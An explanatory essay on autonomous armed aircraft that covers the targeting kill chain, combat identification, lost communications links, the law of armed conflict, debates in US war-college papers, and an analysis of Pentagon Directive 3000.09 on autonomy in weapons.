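# Autonomous Armed Aircraft and the Decision to Attack: Law, Ethics and Military Doctrine

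## How an aircraft attacks a target, and which rules apply

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. An autonomous armed aircraft has no pilot on board, and nobody on the ground approves its individual attacks. With most large armed drones, people still make that decision. Crews on the ground fly the American MQ-9 Reaper over a satellite link, watch its camera feed and decide when to fire. Some other weapons already fit the definition, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles and certain loitering munitions, which are unmanned aircraft that wait over an area and destroy themselves when they strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that armed forces typically use such systems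 against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a person supervising.

Military interest now extends beyond those conditions. An enemy who can jam a radio link can stop any aircraft that needs a person's permission to fire from attacking. One remedy is to let the aircraft fire without permission. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on how air attacks are carried out.

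### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain. The fourth step, "target", is the decision whether and how to attack. For planned attacks, staff do the same work more slowly, choosing targets ahead of time and listing them in a daily schedule of missions. The Air Force was circulating a revision for senior comment in May 2025, according to its *Current Publication TMT Taskers*, so later editions may word the steps differently.

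Suppose that a surveillance aircraft passes over a truck-mounted missile launcher that no planner had listed as a target. Commanders have already told the sensor crews which kinds of target matter and where to look, and an analyst has to find the launcher in the feed. Software could scan the same feed and flag likely launchers. Machines match data faster than analysts do, as *The Autonomy Question* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014) observed.

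In the fix step, staff at the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, point more sensors at the vehicle to confirm its identity and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. Software could combine the sensor reports, calculate coordinates and propose an identity. Operators then track the launcher. If they lose it, they must fix it again, and sometimes find it again. Computers are good at following a moving object, but if the software switched to another truck in traffic, it would apply the earlier identification to the wrong vehicle.

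The decision is often the longest step. Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, check whether the law, the commander's orders and a no-strike list of protected places allow a strike on the launcher, and obtain approval. They use standard programs to estimate weapon effects and collateral damage, but a person uses the results to decide. An autonomous weapon system would instead strike when its sensor readings matched a target profile stored by its makers or users, such as the shape, heat or radar emissions of a type of vehicle.

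In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends an order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it before firing. Software could release the weapon instead of the operator. In the assess step, staff study images of the result and recommend whether to attack again. A program could compare images from before and after the attack, and in an autonomous aircraft that comparison might trigger a second strike.

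Who must approve an attack depends on the mission and the target. On planned missions the crew normally hold the authority to fire. For an unplanned target they may need clearance from a controller in a radar aircraft or on the ground, and some sensitive targets require a decision above the commander of the whole operation. The U.S. Air Force expects the chain to shorten when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, as an armed remotely piloted aircraft can. It acknowledges in its doctrine that the drawbacks of speed include less analysis of the weapon's effects and a greater risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops.

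### Combat identification

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is hostile, friendly, neutral or civilian. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels, which cover the object's side, its type of platform and, where possible, its intent. Crews use several methods, and each can fail in a different way.

The quickest way to identify an aircraft is a coded radio exchange, known as identification friend or foe. An interrogator sends a query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. According to Asia Times, Mode 5, the current American and NATO standard, changes its code every few seconds, while the previous version changed it once a day. The exchange can identify only friends. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, described Mode 5 as a way to identify friendly platforms that carry the equipment, with other techniques needed for enemies and neutrals. An aircraft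 that doesn't reply may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder or the wrong code. Pilots also limit their transmissions to hide from the enemy, which makes them harder for allies to recognise, according to Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023), which describes a manufacturer's products.

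Radar signatures can be used to identify an aircraft's type without its cooperation. Analysts or software classify the aircraft by fine differences in the echo it returns, or by the signals its own radar emits. This works only if someone has recorded that type beforehand and the reading is clean, and distance, viewing angle and jamming all degrade the reading. Knowing the type also may not show which side the aircraft belongs to, since both sides in a war may fly the same model.

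An aircraft's speed, height, course towards friendly forces and use of an agreed corridor are clues to its intent. But a damaged friendly aircraft taking the shortest way home can look like an attacker, and a hostile pilot can follow an airline route. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, therefore treated coordination with civilian air traffic control as part of the identification problem.

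The remaining way to identify a target is to look at it, by eye or camera. Cloud, darkness and distance limit what observers can see, and their expectations can mislead them. In April 1994, American fighter pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) recounts that a later official review found a chain of failures in command, communication, coordination and identification.

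Such errors have continued. On 2 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. Slayton (2026) reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that an F-16 pilot ejected on 4 December because of what the command's preliminary assessment called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". These cases show that human identification is fallible, but they don't show whether software would do better, because nobody publishes the number of correct identifications for comparison.

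### Contested airspace and the lost link

In contested airspace an enemy can shoot at aircraft and disrupt their communications and navigation. Reapers over Afghanistan faced little of this and could circle for hours under full remote control, whereas an aircraft within range of modern missiles cannot safely linger for a better look. The U.S. Air Force warns that attacks on unplanned targets in defended areas may go ahead without the usual escorts that jam radars and suppress missile batteries. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that a pilot who ejected over Kuwait in March after the aircraft was misidentified was hit by an Iranian surface-to-air missile about a month later.

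Jamming can cut the aircraft's link to its controllers, deprive it of satellite navigation and block the data that staff use to check a target's identity, all at the same time. An enemy can also spoof the aircraft by sending false signals that its receiver accepts as real. The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, so a good result on a test range is weaker evidence of wartime performance than it appears.

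Lost link is the loss of the connection between an unmanned aircraft and its controllers. Since the aircraft can no longer receive instructions, someone must decide before take-off what it will do. It can abort the attack, for instance by circling until the link returns or by flying home, but then an enemy can stop the attack with only a jammer. It can also continue the attack on authority that a person gave earlier.

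If an aircraft continues its attack after losing its link, how much of the decision is left to software depends on when the link failed. If a person has already approved an attack on the launcher, the aircraft is carrying out that person's choice, although nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up alongside. If nobody has identified a target before the link fails, the software selects one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy required systems to stop or seek further input if they could not complete an engagement as their operators intended. An aircraft in that position without a link cannot seek input, so it would have to stop.

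Crewed forces have another option when communications fail. The U.S. Air Force assumes that adversaries will be able to degrade its communications, and it trains airmen to act on the commander's intent when cut off from headquarters. Its *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) likewise describes commanders delegating authority to dispersed locations, particularly in contested environments. This approach relies on a trained person at the cut-off location, and an unmanned aircraft on its own has no such person.

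### Degrees of human control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the aircraft can begin an attack itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active. Which label applies depends on the circumstances as well as the design. A supervisor who loses the communications link to the aircraft is out of the loop, even if the system was designed for supervision, and a supervisor cannot in practice stop a weapon that strikes faster than they can react.

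A machine can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. An aircraft can take off, navigate, avoid collisions and land by itself while a person makes every decision about force. By 2014, the Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, was flying large parts of its missions on programmed routines. The Phalanx gun, by contrast, can be fixed to the ground, but it automatically searches for, tracks and fires at incoming projectiles. Land-based versions in Iraq had made more than 100 intercepts by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

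The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. Autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person has defined, is not enough. The Pentagon's directive uses a similar definition, and classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside the ICRC definition, although a hurried operator who accepts every recommendation may exercise almost no judgement.

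### The law of armed conflict

There is no general treaty on autonomous weapons, but the existing law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to them. Many of its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Customary law binds states that have not ratified the treaty, including the United States, to much the same duties.

- **Distinction.** Forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, and must spare civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite advantage at the time.
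- **Proportionality.** Forces may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
- **Weapons review.** Parties to the protocol must determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC adds that they must review it again if a change, such as further machine learning, alters how it selects or attacks targets.

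People must carry out these duties, and an autonomous weapon changes when they can do so. Its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or where or when. The ICRC concludes that the commander must therefore judge, when activating the weapon, every strike it could make across the whole area and time in which it is active. Nobody could do that for a large city over several days, but it is more plausible for an hour over empty sea, or for a loitering munition that attacks only military radars.

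The ICRC regards tanks, warships and military radars as comparatively safe to describe in a target profile, because their military character seldom changes, whereas a civilian truck is a lawful target only while soldiers use it. The United States goes further, according to the U.S. Air Force, and counts military equipment and bases as military objectives as a matter of law, with no need to analyse the advantage of attacking each one. On that view, software that reliably recognised a tank would meet most of the requirement of distinction. It would still have to deal with a crew trying to surrender, and proportionality would remain a separate judgement.

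### Law, policy, doctrine and rules of engagement

Four kinds of rules govern an air attack, and they differ in who can change them. In public debate about autonomous weapons, people often treat any official restriction as if it were law.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States, through treaties and through practice that they accept as law | Every party to a conflict and its fighters; a treaty binds only the states that join it |
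| Policy | A government or defence ministry | Its own officials and forces, until the issuer changes it |
| Doctrine | An armed force | No one in the way an order does; it guides the judgement of the force's members |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and military commanders | The forces under their command, often for a single operation |

In the US Air Force, the Chief of Staff signs the two top-level doctrine publications, and the commander of the LeMay Center, the service's doctrine office, signs the operational publications, including the one on targeting. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the commanders below them issue the US rules of engagement for a particular operation. The Air Force states that these rules "are not law" but are authoritative. They may be stricter than the law of war but never more permissive. Allies flying in the same operation may have different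 rules.

The same attack can therefore break one set of rules and comply with another. In a comment on NATO's targeting doctrine, recorded in NATO (2016), one country noted that commanders may put a place on a no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking it does not necessarily violate the law. A requirement that a person approve every drone strike may likewise be only a policy, in which case the government that issued it can withdraw it without consulting another state.

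### What trust would require

A commander can trust an autonomous armed aircraft only if it works, its use is lawful and someone is accountable for its errors. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others. An aircraft that strikes every utility truck of a certain shape may work as its designers intended, but sending it to a road where fleeing civilians drive such trucks would still be unlawful. A hidden software fault can also cause a lawful, carefully planned attack to kill the wrong people.

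The ICRC maintains that a person always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it, but its paper sets aside the difficulty of holding users to account in practice. That difficulty also arises when people control the weapons. After the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea in December 2024, Abraham reports, its investigation found insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among units. Several commands share responsibility for failures of that kind.

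## Spinelli's 2015 study and the debate in US military colleges

The US armed forces send experienced officers to war colleges, where they study strategy for about a year and often write a research paper. Each paper carries a disclaimer that its views are personal, and no commander has to follow it. From 2005 onwards, several officers wrote papers on autonomous weapons. Most expected the weapons to come, but they disagreed about how much the services had to settle first.

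Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Spinelli, an F-16 test pilot, wrote *The Rise of Robots* at the Air War College in Alabama in the academic year 2014–15. According to Military Hall of Honor's *Christopher J. Spinelli*, a biography based mostly on his performance reports, the paper was 5,000 words long and received an A. The library catalogue entry for a later e-book edition names no author, so the attribution rests on the matching title. Spinelli did not oppose automation. While studying for a master's degree in computer science, he developed a satellite-navigation system that, according to the biography, led to the first documented autonomous flight within 20 feet of another aircraft. Two years after the paper, he took command of a group that tests nearly every aircraft in the Air Force's inventory, as Thuloweit reported in *Spinelli assumes command of 412th Operations Group* (2017).

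### Rules before weapons

Spinelli observed that every branch of the US military already had systems with some ability to attack on their own. He argued that officers have a duty to put the legal framework, policy, ethics, tactics and doctrine in place before they move to fully automated lethal force, so that its use complies with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He divided the paper into legal, ethical and professional implications. The abstract mentions recommendations but doesn't list them.

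Little of this is specific to aircraft. Spinelli opens with SCHAFT, a Japanese robot that won a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by scoring 27 of 32 points on tasks such as driving a vehicle and closing valves. He then turns to the US Navy's swarming boats and the MQ-9 Reaper, an aircraft he offers as an example of the Air Force's work in the field. The Reaper is a weak example because its crew decides when it fires. The abstract also does not mention jamming or lost links.

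The boats support his argument better. Thirteen of them took part in the Navy's exercise. According to Defense One's *Inside the Navy’s Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (2014), Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, the Navy's research chief, envisaged groups of 20 or 30 and expected the system to be fully operational the following year. Yet his office told Freedberg (2014), a defence reporter, that it had not yet addressed when anyone could trust such boats to fire, which was the question Spinelli wanted settled before such systems became operational. Contratto, a US Air Force colonel who also attended the Air War College, considered this normal because many new weapons have entered combat before anyone fully understood their doctrinal, legal and ethical implications.

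### Doctrine written early, to get more from the weapons

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written a decade before Spinelli's study, Guetlein (2005) also asked for doctrine before the weapons arrived, but he wanted it so that the United States could exploit them. Guetlein, an Air Force major at the Naval War College, thought the American insistence on human identification of targets wasted much of the weapons' potential. He expected autonomous weapons to shorten the kill chain from hours to minutes and eventually to seconds, making the person in the loop its weakest part. On communications, he was concerned more with capacity than with jamming. Commercial companies supplied 60 per cent of the military's bandwidth for the war in Afghanistan, and a weapon that did not need a constant control link would use less of it.

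Guetlein's most concrete proposal was that commanders set probability thresholds before launch. For example, an aircraft might have orders to destroy any vehicle that matched the profile of a tank. The commander would require a high probability of correct recognition and a low probability of collateral damage over a heavily populated area, but could relax both requirements over a desert known to be empty of civilians and friendly troops. If a target did not meet the thresholds, the aircraft would hold its fire or request permission from a person.

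The share of a weapon's attacks that fall on civilian vehicles depends on its surroundings as well as its accuracy. Suppose that its software recognises 95 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers. In a district with ten launchers and 1,000 trucks, it would pick out nine or ten launchers and about ten trucks, so roughly half of its attacks would fall on trucks. In a desert with ten launchers and ten trucks, the same software would probably pick out no trucks. A stricter threshold would spare more trucks but let more launchers escape. Guetlein accepted this trade-off, writing that a threshold set too high gives the enemy an advantage and one set too low makes the weapon attack the wrong targets.

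The scheme loses its safeguard in contested airspace, where an aircraft may lose its communications link. The aircraft can then only hold its fire or act on the thresholds that the commander set before take-off. The commander based those thresholds on an estimate of who was on the ground, which may be hours old when the aircraft arrives.

Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, applied similar reasoning to air combat. Trsek, a former F-15 pilot at the Air War College, expressed the risk of using a weapon as

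R = P<sub>f</sub> × C

where P<sub>f</sub> is the probability of misidentifying the target and C is the consequence of doing so. He wanted to judge pilots and machines by the same measure. If a machine's P<sub>f</sub> is no higher than a pilot's, he argued, nobody should reject it on grounds of identification alone. He would begin with objects such as fighters, tanks and missile systems, and leave the identification of individual people for later. Fighter pilots already fire at aircraft 20 or 30 miles away without ever seeing them. Captain Michael Byrnes, also of the Air Force, proposed a pilotless fighter for this kind of combat in the same year.

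Trsek tested his ideas on the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, which killed 26 people. A good imaging sensor and better recognition software might have prevented the F-15 pilots' visual mistake, but they would not have fixed the other failures. The crew of the radar aircraft knew that the helicopters were in the area and failed to tell the pilots, and the helicopters' transponders were on the wrong settings. An unmanned fighter would have received the same bad information.

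The two officers also differed over blame. Guetlein noted that the military always holds the commander responsible, but he thought autonomous weapons made this less clear, and he asked whether the commander, the soldier who deployed the weapon or the programmer should answer for a mistake. Trsek replied that responsibility moves up to whoever sets the thresholds. That works if this person knows how the weapon will behave at the chosen setting, but it works less well for a programming fault that nobody found in testing. Trsek warned that errors in coding the rules of engagement could have widespread effects. Every drone in a fleet would have the same error, whereas a pilot who misunderstands the rules endangers only the targets of one aircraft.

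### The argument from lost links

In *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft*, written for the naval news service USNI News, Majumdar (2014) discussed the US Navy's plans for an unmanned carrier aircraft. The Navy planned to keep a person on the loop and did not intend the aircraft to penetrate strong air defences. Some senior officials, including Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work, wanted an aircraft that could penetrate them.

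Majumdar argues that Chinese missiles may force American carriers to stay more than 1,000 nautical miles from the coast. The Navy would then need a stealthy, very long-range aircraft able to remain inside dense air defences. Majumdar expects China to attack the data links that control it, so the aircraft would have to release weapons without human approval. He cites a recently retired Navy official who acknowledged that full autonomy might be the only effective way to operate such an aircraft against a near-equal enemy.

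The conclusion is wider than the argument supports. Majumdar points out that against a fixed target such as a bunker, the aircraft would differ little from a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies itself to a location programmed by a ship's crew. A person has chosen the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and a broken link does not stop it. A crewed bomber can also attack without a link, and the Air Force was planning a new one at the time. Lost links make autonomy necessary only for targets that the aircraft discovers on the way, in places too dangerous for a crew. Majumdar's example is an S-400 missile battery that nobody had located beforehand. Such targets are a small share of all possible targets, but an air force that cannot attack mobile missile batteries may have trouble reaching the rest.

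Even for such targets, Majumdar thought the change was smaller than it sounds, because pilots already depend on computers for identification. The F-22 and F-35 combine readings from radar and other sensors, and their software classifies each contact as hostile, friendly or unknown. He considered firing without a person a very small technological step from there. He may be right about the technology, since the same software would identify the targets. But a pilot can still notice that a contact classified as hostile is flying at the height and speed of an airliner, and hold fire. Majumdar gave no figures for how often pilots catch such mistakes.

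He recommended starting cautiously, with fixed targets and plainly military ones, such as missile sites, tank columns in the open and warships at sea. He would keep autonomous aircraft out of counter-insurgency for the time being, and out of attacks close to friendly troops until they had been proven in other roles. To show how hard those missions are, he imagined two school buses driving side by side through a town, one full of nuns and the other full of armed terrorists. A human pilot could not easily tell which to attack until someone aboard one of them committed a hostile act. Majumdar also observed that the Pentagon's 2012 directive did not forbid fully autonomous lethal weapons such as the aircraft he described.

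In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a survey published by the Army War College, Caton (2015) gave a more general reason for deciding mission by mission. He described autonomy as a relationship between a machine and its operator that changes with the task and circumstances. He therefore questioned the Defense Department's rule that a remotely controlled aircraft is not autonomous, since an operator may steer the camera while the autopilot flies the aircraft.

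If Caton is right, Spinelli's demand needs more detail. Officers would need separate rules for each mission, not just a single approval for each type of aircraft, because the same aircraft might bomb a programmed bunker one day and search for launchers without a link the next. The rules would also have to cover a link that fails partway through a mission. This would take more work than writing a general framework, but officers could finish it one mission at a time.

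### How much study is enough, and what waiting costs

Spinelli's condition has no obvious end point. Lawyers can complete a weapons review and an air force can publish doctrine, but people will not stop disagreeing about the ethics of automated killing. If officers had to settle that disagreement first, they would wait forever. A more practical standard would cover one kind of mission at a time. It would require lawyers to review the weapon for that use, a named commander to set its thresholds, and testers to show that it identifies targets at least as well as the crews who would otherwise do the job.

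Testing would take the longest. To be 95 per cent confident that software misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will deliberately change those conditions. Guetlein wanted commanders to rely on a proven track record, which a new weapon cannot have. He suggested trying out the doctrine in laboratories and war games. An air force could also run the software aboard crewed aircraft, without giving it control of the weapons, and compare its choices with the pilots'.

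Other officers worried more about delay. Edwards, a wing commander writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, warned that failing to engage with highly automated systems could bring severe military disadvantage and weaken national robotics industries. In the Naval War College paper *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Take the Human Out of the Loop*, Del Re argued that the most important reason to adopt the weapons is that they will save lives, which implies that people die because of the delay. An essay from the Mitchell Institute (2024), an air-power think tank, called international efforts to over-regulate or ban the weapons counterproductive.

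Guetlein added that other countries would build autonomous weapons if the United States did not. He compared them to nuclear weapons, arguing that nations had rushed to acquire those and that society had learned to trust commanders to use them well. The comparison gives his argument little support, because the United States responded to nuclear weapons by taking the decision to use them away from operational commanders. Only the president can authorise their use.

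The military disadvantage of waiting depends on the war. Against an enemy who could not jam American links, as in Afghanistan, the United States would lose little by keeping a person in the loop. In a war with China, it might have to give up attacks on mobile missile batteries or risk aircrews' lives to carry them out, and a rival that did not wait could gain a real advantage. But a rival's decision to move sooner would not make American software more accurate or release American forces from the law of armed conflict.

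Spinelli's sequence also does not require the services to stop building the aircraft. They could develop and test them while lawyers and doctrine writers work, and require a person's approval for every attack in the meantime. If a war then created pressure to drop that requirement, commanders would at least know how the software had performed. They could not run thousands of trials in the first week of fighting. Spinelli and Guetlein wanted different things from doctrine, but they had the same reason to start early. Military institutions seldom move quickly. In October 2017, Air University Press accepted *Debating in Hi-Def* (Field, 2019), in which a Marine captain called for more detailed understanding of autonomous weapons, and published it twenty months later.

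### The questions left to answer

Spinelli named law, policy, ethics, tactics and doctrine as subjects that officers should settle. For an armed aircraft that may lose its link, these subjects raise questions that someone would have to answer before a particular mission. Some answers would belong in published air force doctrine, and others in legal reviews or government policy.

- In law, for which targets, places and lengths of time can reviewers approve the aircraft's software, and who repeats the review after an update?
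- In policy, which official may let the aircraft attack without a person's approval, and does that permission survive the loss of the link?
- In ethics, if the software makes fewer mistakes than pilots do, does any objection remain to letting it decide whom to kill?
- In tactics, how can crewed and unmanned aircraft fight in the same airspace without attacking each other? Guetlein expected commanders to keep them in separate areas until they trusted the machines.
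- In doctrine, who sets the thresholds for identification and civilian harm, on what evidence, and who answers for it when an aircraft stays within them and still destroys the wrong target?

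## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 specifies who must approve a weapon that can attack without a person's consent to each target. It is department policy, so the department can rewrite it, and Congress could replace it with a law. When the Congressional Research Service published *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* in 2016, no statute covered the subject, and the directive had become de facto national policy.

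Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists another version from May 2017. Horowitz's office at the Pentagon wrote a fuller revision, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24. The new material included ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group to help with reviews. The Pentagon described the revision as "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for changing little.

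The 2012 definitions, as the Future of Life Institute quotes them, referred to a "human operator" and to "human-supervised" weapons, which the 2023 text changed to "operator" and "operator-supervised". The change matters less than it seems to because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person, as the legal scholar Sari (2026) notes, so software cannot be one.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the January 2023 text remains the latest known version.

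### Where semi-autonomous ends

The current published version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. The weapon need not contain AI. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has deployed since 1980, qualifies when its crew switch it to automatic mode.

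The software of a semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, control when the weapon fires and guide it to impact. The operator has to decide only which targets, or specific groups of targets, to attack.

The glossary's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of ships. A general class of targets, such as a model of tank or aircraft, does not qualify. An operator who orders an attack on four bombers visible on radar has selected a specific target group, but one who orders an attack on any bomber of that model has not, even if the same four turn out to be the only ones in the area.

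The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed aircraft, mines, unguided bombs or munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance with a laser.

### Judgment without a person in the loop

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define this phrase, although it defines minor terms such as "operating state".

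The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz recalls that before the revision many people inside the Pentagon thought the weapons were forbidden, while campaigners outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them. Senior officials still refer to a human-in-the-loop requirement, but the phrase does not appear in the document, and Horowitz confirms that his office left it out on purpose.

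Horowitz describes human judgment as an informed decision by a person before the use of force. To use the Phalanx, a commander authorises the ship's defence and a sailor turns on the automatic mode. Nobody approves each shot, but both people have made decisions they can be held accountable for. On this reading, a commander who sends out an unmanned aircraft with orders to find and attack enemy bombers has also exercised judgment, although no one is in the loop when it fires.

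The directive limits what a commander can delegate to a weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Loss of the radio link alone does not require an aircraft to stop, so it may keep attacking within its assigned area and time. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for them.

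One of the ethical principles calls for an ability to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. This provision is harder to apply without a link, because a controller cannot switch off an aircraft that no longer receives signals. Designers might satisfy the principle with an automatic cut-off, such as one that sends the aircraft home when its sensors give conflicting readings, but this would work only for faults the aircraft can detect. Horowitz evidently does not regard the ability to recall a weapon as essential, since one of his examples of acceptable human judgment involves a missile that nobody can override after launch.

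### Testing without a pass mark

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo hardware and software checks and realistic trials, whichever purchasing route a service uses. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and weaknesses to cyber attack, and must test the weapon against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. This partly addresses the ICRC's concern that weapons perform worse in war than on a test range, although testers can only guess which countermeasures a future enemy will choose.

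For weapons that use AI, testers have to confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly with new data. After the first operational tests, the services continue to collect data and check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none itself. Two sets of reviewers could therefore both claim to have followed the directive even if one accepted 300 independent trials without a mistake and the other demanded 3,000, a tenfold difference in the error rate they would rule out.

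### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two stages. The first review comes after the early design work and before formal development. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The second review also covers prototypes, so a service could not avoid it by sending an experimental aircraft to war.

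The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they need a full legal review, trained operators, a plan for monitoring the weapon in use, and evidence from realistic tests.

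Horowitz describes this as a simple checklist of things that any weapon should be able to do. He also says the directive does not regulate research, experiments or prototyping. He is right that these need no senior approval, but the directive's general rules apply to the design and testing of weapons.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again after a modification if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become so different that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This requirement conflicts with the directive's aim of fast software updates. If an enemy changes its radar signals, commanders will want new software within days, and testers must show that engineers can supply it, but a large enough change would send the weapon back to the three officials. The directive does not explain how large a change has to be.

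Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews, though they still need testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which their makers intend them to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that select equipment as targets, not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed unmanned craft, again by selecting equipment;
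- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The exemption for defending unmanned craft could apply to a weapon on an unmanned fighter that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. No senior official would have to review the weapon so long as an operator supervised it. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene, but it does not address whether the exemption would still apply if enemy jamming prevented them from intervening during a flight.

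In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The Pentagon must still test the weapon and review its legality, but in wartime the deputy secretary could use a waiver to put an autonomous aircraft into service without the other officials' approval. The physicist Gubrud (2015) criticised a similar provision in the directive's first version.

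Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are. Human Rights Watch recounts that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through one. An official declined to discuss individual weapons when campaigners asked in January 2023, and the Pentagon gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. Officials may have approved several weapons, rejected some or never held a review.

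### Three weapons under the directive

A drone whose pilot approves every target is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if software finds and recommends the targets. It stays semi-autonomous if the link fails after the pilot has chosen a missile launcher and the drone completes that attack. But if its makers add a mode in which it looks for other launchers whenever the link fails, the drone has an autonomous mode. It then loses the exemption and needs both reviews, even if the pilot approves every target on most missions.

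Suppose a commander sends an unmanned fighter to attack any aircraft of a listed type inside a box of airspace for two hours. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but a type is not a specific target group, so the fighter is an autonomous weapon system. It needs both reviews because it is searching for targets to attack, not defending anything. The reviewers could approve it, but they would want to know how the software distinguishes the listed type from an airliner and what happens if a friendly air force flies the same model.

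Horowitz discusses a similar case, in which a future version of the US Air Force's drone wingmen has authority to attack enemy bombers. He considers the commander who ordered the mission responsible for the result. If the commander instead selected a particular flight of bombers before the drone lost its link, the attack would be semi-autonomous, even with the same aircraft and software. The drone would still need the reviews because it also has an autonomous mode.

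The third weapon is a missile that finds its target after launch. A pilot might see two enemy bombers on radar and fire from 30 miles away. The missile then flies towards where they should be, switches on its seeker and homes in on what it detects. The directive treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. If an airliner has flown into the seeker's field of view, the missile may hit it instead, but the directive still classes the missile as semi-autonomous.

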